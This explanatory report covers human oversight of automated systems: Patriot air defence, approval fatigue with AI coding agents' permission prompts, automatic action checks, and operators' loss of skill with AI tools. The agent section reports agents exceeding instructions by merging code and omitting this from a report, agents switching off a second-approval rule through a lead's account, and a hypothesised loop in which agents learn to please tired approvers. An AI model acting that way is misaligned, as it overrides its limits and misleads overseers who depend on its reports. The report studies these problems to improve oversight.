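The cadets were about half as likely to follow wrong AI advice. They changed their answers about equally often for the AI and the human analyst, but paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That would be true in a real unit where labels like "extensively tested" are accurate, but in the experiment the advisers with that label were wrong just as often as the others.

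Another possible explanation is that the cadets resisted the advice because they were better at recognising aircraft. Members of the public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, so many of them probably could not check the advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five rounds measure skill only roughly. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the idea that teaching cadets about AI protected them.

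The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. But only about half of the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject about 90% of the correct advice. The count seems to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already agreed with the AI, so it is a poor measure of underreliance.

Most importantly for a designer, everyone in the study had the friction of answering before seeing the advice. The study may therefore show that training adds something to answering first, but not that training can replace it. A better test would be to train a random half of the cadets and show every cadet the advice before they answer. The study also compared cadets surveyed in 2025 with members of the public from nine countries surveyed in 2022. None of the participants were in danger when they answered.

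The evidence from real crews is less encouraging. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but some of that training had taught it the wrong habits. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, yet Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occur in tests, especially when events depart from the script. Training for such decisions should include many false alarms and practice at judging tracks without the tool.

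### Nominal approval or open delegation

If an operator has no real chance to check the machine, asking for approval may be worse than letting the machine decide openly, because the approval can make an organisation think it has a safeguard. Hawley says that for roughly 20 years US air-defence systems have been required to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody has clearly defined, and that people claim to meet this requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. An army that admitted the machine was deciding would have had a stronger reason to narrow Patriot's criteria before the war.

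*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems used by at least 60 countries, argues that the spread of automated short-range systems has helped make weak human control seem acceptable. Operators who approve decisions in name only are also left to take the blame for decisions they had no means of making well. In medicine, the FDA avoids relying on such approval by generally regulating software for urgent decisions as a device, even though a doctor makes the final decision.

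Weak review can still save lives. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were mistakes. Suppose stopping a correct engagement is as bad as allowing a mistaken one, and review takes no extra time. Crews who stop only 10% of mistaken engagements then do more good than harm as long as they wrongly stop fewer than about 2% of the correct ones.

Open delegation doesn't make the machine more accurate either. Patriot was in automatic mode when it fired at the false track and hit the F-18. On the Vincennes, a system following a simple rule might have fired sooner than the captain did, because the crew had entered the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy" and it was approaching without answering. The captain held his fire at 20 miles although his adviser wanted to engage.

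The better choice also depends on what is in the sky. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control because Patriot was operating among thousands of friendly flights. Hawley also criticises how the Army used automatic mode, but he accepts automatic mode against a mass missile attack because operators could not keep up if they checked each target.

Nominal approval is worse than open delegation when an organisation counts the approval as a safeguard without evidence that operators catch mistakes. An army can test whether they do by adding false tracks to exercises. If crews stop the system from engaging some of these tracks without also stopping many real engagements, the approval is worth keeping. If they stop almost none, the army should give them more time or better information, or delegate openly. Open delegation still needs a named commander who is accountable for the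 system's limits and for switching it on, and a display that always shows whether the system will fire by itself.

### Working through the Tornado case

The table applies each option to the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado.

| Option | Change at the battery | Would it have saved the Tornado? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge earlier** | Limit the criteria to the known threat from Iraq; set safe routes for returning aircraft | Probably | The system may miss an unexpected kind of missile |
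| **Ask someone with time** | Headquarters checks the track against the wider air picture | Likely, if the communications worked | Too slow for many ballistic missiles |
| **Buy time** | Hold fire briefly, then classify the track again | Probably | Less time to stop a real missile |
| **Delegate openly** | Let the system fire without approval | No, unless the criteria also changed | No person can stop a mistake |

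A sensible design would combine several of these and treat the two kinds of missile differently. During a heavy ballistic missile attack, commanders could openly allow automatic fire within preset limits, then withdraw that permission when the attack ended.

For a suspected anti-radiation missile, the system would hold fire until close to the last moment when an interception was still likely to work. Meanwhile, it would keep checking the track's speed and path, and the crew would ask headquarters or a neighbouring battery whether a friendly aircraft was due. The screen would show what had changed since the first classification, and there would be separate controls for ending the hold and firing the interceptor.

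Some risk would remain for the battery and the ground troops it was protecting, so their commander should decide before the war how long a crew may wait. The fresh check is essential because waiting alone may achieve nothing. The captain of the Vincennes waited as the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about ten before he fired, but his crew gave him more wrong reports in that time and he never saw the altitude for himself.

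## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. It often stops to ask its user's permission, so the user may have hundreds of decisions to make in a day. Each is smaller than the decision a Patriot crew faced when it had about a minute to judge one radar track. Most of the evidence on how people answer these requests comes from programmers.

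### What changes when the tool acts

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's users want their task finished but must also oversee the agent doing it. Every minute they spend studying a command delays the task.

People also have far more code to check. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that the company's model, Claude, writes about 80% of the code they add to the shared codebase. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 69% agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with agents.

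Agents can also act before the checks on their work have run. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes an agent at a financial software startup that merged seven sets of code changes in 58 seconds. For six of them, the automatic tests started 8 to 11 minutes later. The tests passed, but they ran too late to stop a faulty change from being merged.

Many permission prompts give the user little information for judging the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had switched approval off, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

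### How often people approve, and how carefully

Approval fatigue is when people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most actions are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

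A test with 1,053 paid testers is much stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, which could explain part of the drop. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most users.

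People without a software background did better with fewer, plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action, spent about eight seconds on each, and blocked 60% of the seven. For another group, software approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for participants to review, including all seven overreaching ones. This group spent about 12 seconds per prompt but blocked only 54% of the seven, so the extra time brought no visible benefit.

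Code review records show how long it took to get a decision, not how long reviewers spent reading. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that people accepted agents' performance fixes after a median of 1.2 hours and rejected them after 24.3. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the rate at which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Either fatigue or improvement in the agents could explain these shifts. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because of a backlog.

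Many developers say they skim permission requests from AI agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 practitioners. Of these, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time.

Being careful with code doesn't seem to make people careful with permissions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long they had used agents. Designers should therefore not expect warnings about past incidents to make users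 read approval prompts.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these lapses are part of a larger problem, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight requires attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and skill at the underlying task. Approving routine steps uses up attention, and handing over the work leaves people less familiar with it and less practised. They are then poorly prepared to notice a rare failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

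The test with the dangerous command is direct evidence that attention declines within a session. Much of the separate evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for a loss of skill over months concerns people who used AI to write or decide something, rather than people who approved an agent's steps. They call for more research on how oversight affects people.

They also describe a feedback loop that would make matters worse:

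1. A tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the agent.
3. The agent learns to produce what users approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
4. Users find such output easier to skim, so their approvals say even less about its quality.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stands in for correct work. But Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and report no agent that has gone through all four steps. They support parts of it with studies in which users preferred flattering models and agents concealed their failures. OpenAI similarly worries that a model trained too hard to win approval from an automatic code reviewer may learn habits that make later review worse, though that reviewer is software and doesn't get tired.

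The loop is easiest to break at its second step. A developer could count an approval as a success only if the work later passed its tests and nobody reversed it. A smaller version of the loop could arise without retraining if a tool learns from past approvals which actions to stop asking about. It would stop asking about exactly the actions its user no longer reads. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as settled preferences.

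### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that agents change faster than people can adjust, and that users must authorise an agent's actions while a plan is under way, whereas a search engine returns pages for them to judge.

The usage data give the objection some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as evidence that experienced users watch the agent instead of approving each step. Some probably do, but anyone who has turned off the prompts can only intervene by interrupting. Users most often interrupted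 to supply missing technical context or corrections, so the figures don't show whether they catch dangerous actions.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools will not be enough, because explanations help only a reader who is still paying attention and no screen can fix a session that is too long. They are right about explanations, but their argument is weaker against software that blocks dangerous actions by itself, because it needs no attention from the user.

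The last objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will not need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that agents trained on users' preferences would also learn the mistakes users make when tired. The second point depends on the unproven loop. More simply, today's agents still exceed their instructions. At Manji's company, an agent told to research and take no action merged two sets of code changes and did not mention the merges in its report.

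### Limits, sign-off and finished batches

A designer can save the most attention by letting the agent act without approval within set limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks the agent can reach. The software has to enforce such limits, because an agent can ignore a written instruction, as Manji's did. Agents at the same company also used the technical lead's account to switch off the rule that required a second person's approval.

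Users remove limits that are too tight. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Limits can also miss harm that builds up over several steps, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns. An agent allowed to read patient records, write summaries and email suppliers could cause a serious leak by doing all three in a row.

Letting users set the limits themselves worked poorly in Yan's experiment. One group set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action from the start. The groups were not fully randomised, but the result is a reason for the organisation to set the limits.

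Asking users to approve only consequential steps focuses their attention where a mistake would do the most harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether they could be undone. Few actions may need approval by that standard, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions taken through its programming interface were irreversible. The approach fails if actions are sorted wrongly or if the approval prompt hides their consequences. Users can also approve a whole plan in advance, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes, but the agent may depart from the plan once it starts.

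A user who reviews a finished batch can judge related changes together and see the actual result. This works when someone can undo the changes, but not for an email the agent has already sent. Batches can also grow too large, and Salesforce's *Scaling code reviews* reports that oversized changes often get superficial review. At Manji's company, an engineer approved eight related sets of changes within ten minutes. The agent then combined them into a single set of 1,325 changed lines across 56 files, which the engineer also approved, though the record doesn't show how closely anyone reviewed the combined set.

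### Automatic checks and stated reasons

In the test with 1,053 people, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Participants had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Participants caught about 15% of the commands the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

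The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of changes does not authorise overwriting their history.

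Anthropic and OpenAI sell these agents and benefit when users feel safe interrupting them less often. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Automatic checks can also wrongly report success. A script at Manji's company recorded four merges as passing their tests when three had failed and the fourth had not been tested in time.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking for a reason at chosen points, for example "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Answering takes some thought and leaves a record for later review. But there is little evidence that such questions improve decisions, since assumption checks on AI-written drafts did not clearly beat no check at all. The person approving can also have an agent write the reason. One of Manji's engineers had agents draft the text of reviews and then checked the agents' findings. The same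 engineer approved two changes on condition that someone first fixed a wrong figure, but the software treated both as ordinary approvals and the changes went ahead without the fix. A form that asks for reasons therefore needs a separate option for "not until this is done".

### An agent that proposes 200 actions a day

Suppose an agent helps a booking clerk in the imaginary hospital. It proposes 200 actions a day, such as looking up referrals, moving appointments and drafting letters. Five of these are irreversible because they send something to a patient or permanently delete a record.

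If the clerk approves every action at eight seconds each, approvals take about 27 minutes a day, including 40 seconds for the five irreversible actions. In Yan's measurements, a language model sorting agents' tools missed 14% of those it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should not have. If software with the same error rates sorted the actions first, the clerk would see about 12 prompts a day, about four of them for irreversible actions.

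The last three rows of the table give estimates of how many of every 100 mistaken irreversible actions the clerk would catch. These estimates use catch rates from the two experiments, so they are only illustrative.

| | Approve all 200 | Approve only what the software flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts a day** | 200 | About 12 |
| **Time for each, if the clerk spends 27 minutes** | 8 seconds | Over 2 minutes |
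| **Irreversible actions nobody sees** | None | 14% |
| **Caught, if the clerk tires like the paid testers** | 8 | 15 |
| **Caught, if fewer prompts raise the clerk's catch rate to 60%** | 8 | 52 |
| **Caught, if the clerk catches 60% however many prompts there are** | 60 | 52 |

Sorting is better unless the clerk can stay alert through all 200 prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model, in which safety is highest when the software sends reviewers only some of the risky actions, because reviewers tire. But the increase from 15 to 52 depends on the clerk using the time saved to check each prompt more carefully. In Yan's experiment, people given fewer prompts spent only four more seconds on each.

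The sorting misses some irreversible actions, but a clerk who had to approve every action would catch few of the mistakes among them. Over 250 working days, about 175 irreversible actions would go ahead without review. If one in 50 were a mistake, there would be three or four mistakes a year. A clerk who reviewed every action and tired as the testers did would catch one of these every three or four years.

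A consistent sorting error is more dangerous than scattered ones. If the software treats cancelling an appointment as reversible, although another patient can take the slot within minutes, every wrong cancellation goes through without a person's approval. The software's confidence scores would not reliably reveal the error. Yan's sorter gave five of ten difficult tools different action labels when it classified them repeatedly, yet only three of 120 tools had confidence scores low enough to be sent to a person. The hospital should therefore write the list of irreversible actions itself and use the software only for actions not on the list.

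Holding each letter for an hour before sending it, and each cancelled slot before releasing it, would let the clerk undo many actions that are otherwise irreversible, so fewer would need approval in advance. The agent would have its own account and could not skip the hold or change its own limits. An automatic check would compare names and addresses, and the clerk would review the day's reversible changes in small groups, one patient at a time. For the few actions that still need approval, the prompt would state the effect in plain words, such as which appointment the patient loses and when the next one is free.

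## Keeping the operator's skill over months and years

The booking clerk who gets about a dozen prompts a day no longer arranges most of the hospital's appointments. This division of work is sensible on any single day, but after two years the clerk may have forgotten which clinics need a blood test first, and may approve a letter that an experienced clerk would have stopped. A doctor who judges only the nodules that set off a trigger could lose skill in the same way. Operators need to keep making decisions to stay good at them, so a rule that gives the best result on each decision can give worse results over the years.

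### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators in industrial plants lose their skills when their work is automated. Designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, but they still leave operators the tasks that designers could not automate, such as taking over when something goes wrong. Skills deteriorate when people do not use them, so someone who was an expert before the automation may be a beginner by the time it fails. People who supervise a highly automated plant may therefore need more training than those who ran it by hand.

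*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a short spell of manual work helps people notice automation failures. Participants monitored an automated engine display for three half-hour sessions while doing two other flight tasks by hand. Some took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Until then, everyone had been poor at noticing failures. Afterwards, those who had taken over noticed significantly more of them than those who never did. This is a good reason to give operators some manual work, but the study measured attention over an hour and a half and did not test whether manual work preserves expertise over years.

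### Endoscopists without their AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill at this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%,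 a drop of 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Venet Osmani offers other explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. He points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the extra work to a pause in Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. This may also have changed the mix of patients.

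The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, while the drop from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men was not significant. The rate fell most at the centre where it had started highest, as would happen if that starting rate had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the growths that the endoscopists missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones, although advanced adenomas are too rare for this to be certain.

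A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. They counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure doctors can record without waiting for laboratory results.

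| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, once AI had been in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced endoscopists (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any effect may fade once the tool is gone. The experienced Norwegians also may never have relied on the AI much, since it did not raise their detection rate. The trial does not rule out a real decline, because its margin of error for experienced endoscopists includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, and counting only larger polyps would hide a decline in detecting small ones.

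The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre over three years. Endoscopists' unaided detection did not decline, and those who were already good at it improved. The research team included developers of the AI system, and Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may change over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

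A cleaner test would randomly assign people either to use a tool and then lose it or never to have it, and then compare the two groups' results. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call this difference in results the skilling effect in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study had a group that never used AI. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help addressed changes in behaviour under repeated use.

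For experienced operators, one study with serious confounders suggests a loss of skill, and two others do not. Hospitals therefore have reason to measure operators' unaided skill, but not enough evidence to assume it is falling.

In the Polish study, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. This was three percentage points higher than their unaided rate in the same months, but three points lower than their unaided rate before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the unaided doctors in them have already become worse. Buyers who rely on such trials could overestimate how much a tool helps.

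### Learning a task with AI

Beginners have less skill to lose, but relying on a tool may keep them from acquiring it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. Another group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers, instead of answers. This version raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm in the exam, but these students did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

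In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave half of the programmers an AI assistant. The group with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the other group, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

Both experiments tested people soon after they had used AI, so they provide little evidence about a doctor's years of training. Results from medicine are more mixed. The inexperienced Norwegians found more polyps with AI, but when they later worked without it, they did no better than before, after adjustment for their patients. AI may not be the reason, because in other research trainees stopped improving after their first 300 colonoscopies. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*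 (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, reports that training with AI improved later colonoscopies.

The kind of help a tool gives may explain some of these differences. A box around a polyp shows a trainee what to look for, but the trainee still has to steer the camera and judge the polyp. When a chatbot solves an equation for a student, the student gets no practice solving it.

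### How skill and reliance affect each other

Operators who lose skill have more reason to rely on the tool, and relying on it costs them more skill. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turned this loop into a mathematical model. A person does many similar tasks and delegates a share *p* of them to an AI. The person's skill *h* and the AI's skill *a* both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Two equations describe how fast skill and delegation change:

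change in *h* = *h*(1 − *h*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *h*) − *d* · *p* · *h*]

change in *p* = *v* · *p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *h*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, tasks the person does alone raise skill, by more when there is more left to learn, and delegated tasks lower it at a rate set by *d*. In the second, people compare their average error with the AI's, which are the squared terms. Delegation grows when the AI's error is smaller and shrinks when the person's error is smaller, at a speed set by *v*. The factors in front of the brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

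If *p* never changed, skill would settle at a single level. Because *p* responds to results, almost everyone ends up in one of two states, either highly skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. For someone exactly as good as the AI, it lies at

*p* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *d* · *a*)

With Huang and Vishnoi's default values (*a* = 0.5, *d* = 2, *v* = 3), that person keeps their skill if they start by delegating less than a third of tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the limit drops to 11%. The limit is lower for less skilled people, so beginners are at greatest risk.

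Solving the equations numerically shows how much a small difference can matter. The table shows three people who start with a skill of 0.40, slightly below the AI's. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Time | Never delegates: skill | Starts at 20%: skill and share delegated | Starts at 30%: skill and share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40, 20% | 0.40, 30% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50, 25% | 0.43, 41% |
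| 4 | 0.76 | 0.56, 22% | 0.39, 55% |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.69, 8% | 0.18, 96% |

The person who starts at 30% improves at first, so an early skills test would look reassuring. The average error in the finished work, counting the person's tasks and the AI's together, is lower at every later time in the table than at the start, even after the person has lost more than half their skill. An employer who checks only finished work would therefore not notice the decline until the AI failed.

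Huang and Vishnoi examine several ways to move the boundary. In one, people cut their reliance faster whenever they see that they do better than the AI, which lets more of them keep their skill. This only helps people who already outperform the AI, so it would change nothing for the learner at 0.40.

In the model, adding a penalty such as friction to every delegated task helps the learner who starts by delegating 30% of tasks. A penalty of 0.11 cancels the AI's initial advantage (0.36 − 0.25), and the learner ends up highly skilled. Practising alone first also works. After about 0.7 units of time without AI, the learner is as good as the AI and can safely start delegating 30%.

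Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and do not predict anyone's career. The model's most doubtful assumption is that people become perfect with enough practice, and so eventually outperform any imperfect AI. That may be false for adjusting insulin. The model also assumes that operators either do a task alone or hand it over, whereas many check the tool's advice and may learn from it. When Huang and Vishnoi tried a version in which people learn from the AI's work, a low-skill state still appeared, though skill no longer fell to zero.

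### Remedies and who pays for them

| Remedy | What it offers | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Scheduled unaided work** | Practice on real cases | Patients who miss the tool's help |
| **Rotation between doing the task and checking the tool** | Practice and a rest from monitoring | Staff and employer, through handovers and slower work |
| **Simulator practice** | Rare failures, without risk to anyone | The employer, in staff time and equipment |
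| **Help that teaches, such as hints or answering first** | Practice during normal work | Operators, in time and effort |
| **Protected training for novices** | A foundation before reliance begins | Novices' patients and supervisors |

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. In a letter printed beside it, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular sessions without AI for trainees.

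Unaided work on real patients is the hardest of these remedies to justify. The Polish centres could switch the AI off because colonoscopy with and without it were both routine care, but that argument weakens as the evidence for a tool gets stronger. The doctors who most need practice without AI are also the ones whose patients would lose most by it. In Norway, experienced endoscopists' patients would have lost nothing measurable from an unaided day. For inexperienced endoscopists, detection was 7.6 percentage points lower before AI than with it, so about one patient in 13 would have missed out on a finding. A 2026 meta-analysis of randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, is further evidence that trainees' patients benefit from AI.

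A hospital can estimate whether the trade is worthwhile. Let *u* be the share of cases that operators do unaided for practice, and *B* the tool's benefit in each of those cases. Let *n* be the share of cases in which the result depends on the operator's own skill, because the tool is out of service or wrong, and *L* the loss in each of those cases if the operator is out of practice. Unaided work pays if

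*n* · *L* > *u* · *B*

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which *B* was about eight percentage points, and their own result would make *L* six. Practising unaided on 10% of cases would then be worthwhile only if the operator's skill decided more than 13% of cases, and practising on 1% only if it decided more than 1.3%. Both thresholds would be higher if practice prevented only part of the loss. Frequent unaided work is therefore hard to justify when a tool is reliable and has a large benefit, but easy to justify when the tool adds little.

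The remedy with the least risk to patients is to let the operator judge first and then show the advice. The operator gets practice and can still use the tool's advice for the patient, although doctors who have already answered tend to ignore good advice. In colonoscopy, a supervisor could watch the AI's marks on a separate screen while the trainee looks without them, and point out a missed polyp before the camera moves past it. Operators can also learn from hints, as people did in the maths experiment, but designers should not rely on this. In Buçinca's larger experiment, software trained to choose helpful explanations did not significantly improve learning.

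Simulators are useful for practising responses to failures that are too rare or dangerous to practise on patients, such as losing the AI halfway through a busy day, but they can only present failures that somebody thought to include. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation to protect attention. Rotation also spreads practice across the staff, which in a small clinic can leave everyone with too few cases to stay skilled. It may be better to have two people who do the task often than ten who do it twice a year.

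### Letting a skill go

Keeping every skill would be a waste, because doctors could spend the time it takes to maintain an obsolete one learning something more useful to patients. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that what looks like deskilling may be "skill reallocation", which they compare to the effect of calculators and autopilots. If software reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist can pay less attention to scanning each image and more to exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter.

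But nobody has shown that the Polish endoscopists put their freed attention to better use. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, and they worry that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching. The tools they discuss do not warn doctors when they have not exposed part of the bowel wall, so a doctor who has stopped searching could miss whatever is there. Catherine Menon, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that a cyber-attack could suddenly make the AI unavailable.

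Spotting polyps is also harder than arithmetic to separate from the rest of the job, because the same act of looking finds the polyps and reveals what the tool has missed. Before letting a skill go, an organisation should have:

1. **Proof that the tool is better.** It should outperform operators who are in practice, on local cases and for each important group of patients. Beating operators who have already lost skill proves little.
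2. **A fallback.** Staff can postpone the work, use a separate system or send it to people who can still do it.
3. **Another way to catch errors.** Laboratory results, follow-up or independent samples should reveal the tool's mistakes without relying on the skill that operators are losing.
4. **A reserve of experts.** Some people must stay good enough to train others and to judge new versions of the tool.
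5. **A known way back.** The organisation should know how long retraining takes and keep the fallback running for at least that long.

An organisation that cannot meet these conditions should pay for practice. Even one that meets them may need to teach novices the skill.

In the imaginary hospital, most outpatient staff could stop calculating insulin doses themselves once a local trial has shown that the tool is better. A few diabetes nurses would keep calculating doses by hand for a small number of stable patients, and would compare their dose with the tool's before giving the insulin. Twice a year, the clinic would rehearse a day without the software.

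Doctors who assess thyroid nodules already get some practice, because they answer before seeing the tool's score on doubtful nodules and on about one in 20 of the rest, chosen at random. Trainees need more practice and a more typical mix of cases, since people learn what a suspicious nodule looks like partly by seeing many harmless ones. They should answer first on every nodule and learn each result, with a supervisor who sees the tool's score from the start. If experienced doctors' first answers become less accurate over the years, the hospital can raise their random share from one in 20 to one in ten. This would take more of their time, but every patient would still have the benefit of the tool.

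## Testing whether the balance is right

A hospital has to keep measuring the answers its doctors give before they see the AI's advice, or it will not notice if those answers get worse. It also has to measure what the doctors decide after they see the advice, and overall accuracy is not enough for that.

### Turning the four outcomes into rates

A tester who has counted the four outcomes can calculate two rates:

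agreement with right advice, *A* = correct acceptances / (correct acceptances + underreliance)

correction of wrong advice, *C* = correct rejections / (correct rejections + overreliance)

If the tool is right in a share *T* of yes-or-no cases, the final accuracy is

*T* · *A* + (1 − *T*) · *C*

The tester compares this with both the tool's own accuracy (*T*) and the accuracy of people who work without the tool. When there are more than two options, an operator can reject wrong advice and choose another wrong answer, so the tester should count an error as corrected only if the final answer is right.

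Operators who cannot tell right advice from wrong will follow both equally often. A simple measure of discrimination is therefore how often an operator follows right advice minus how often they follow wrong advice, or *A* − (1 − *C*). It is zero for someone who accepts all advice and for someone who decides by tossing a coin.

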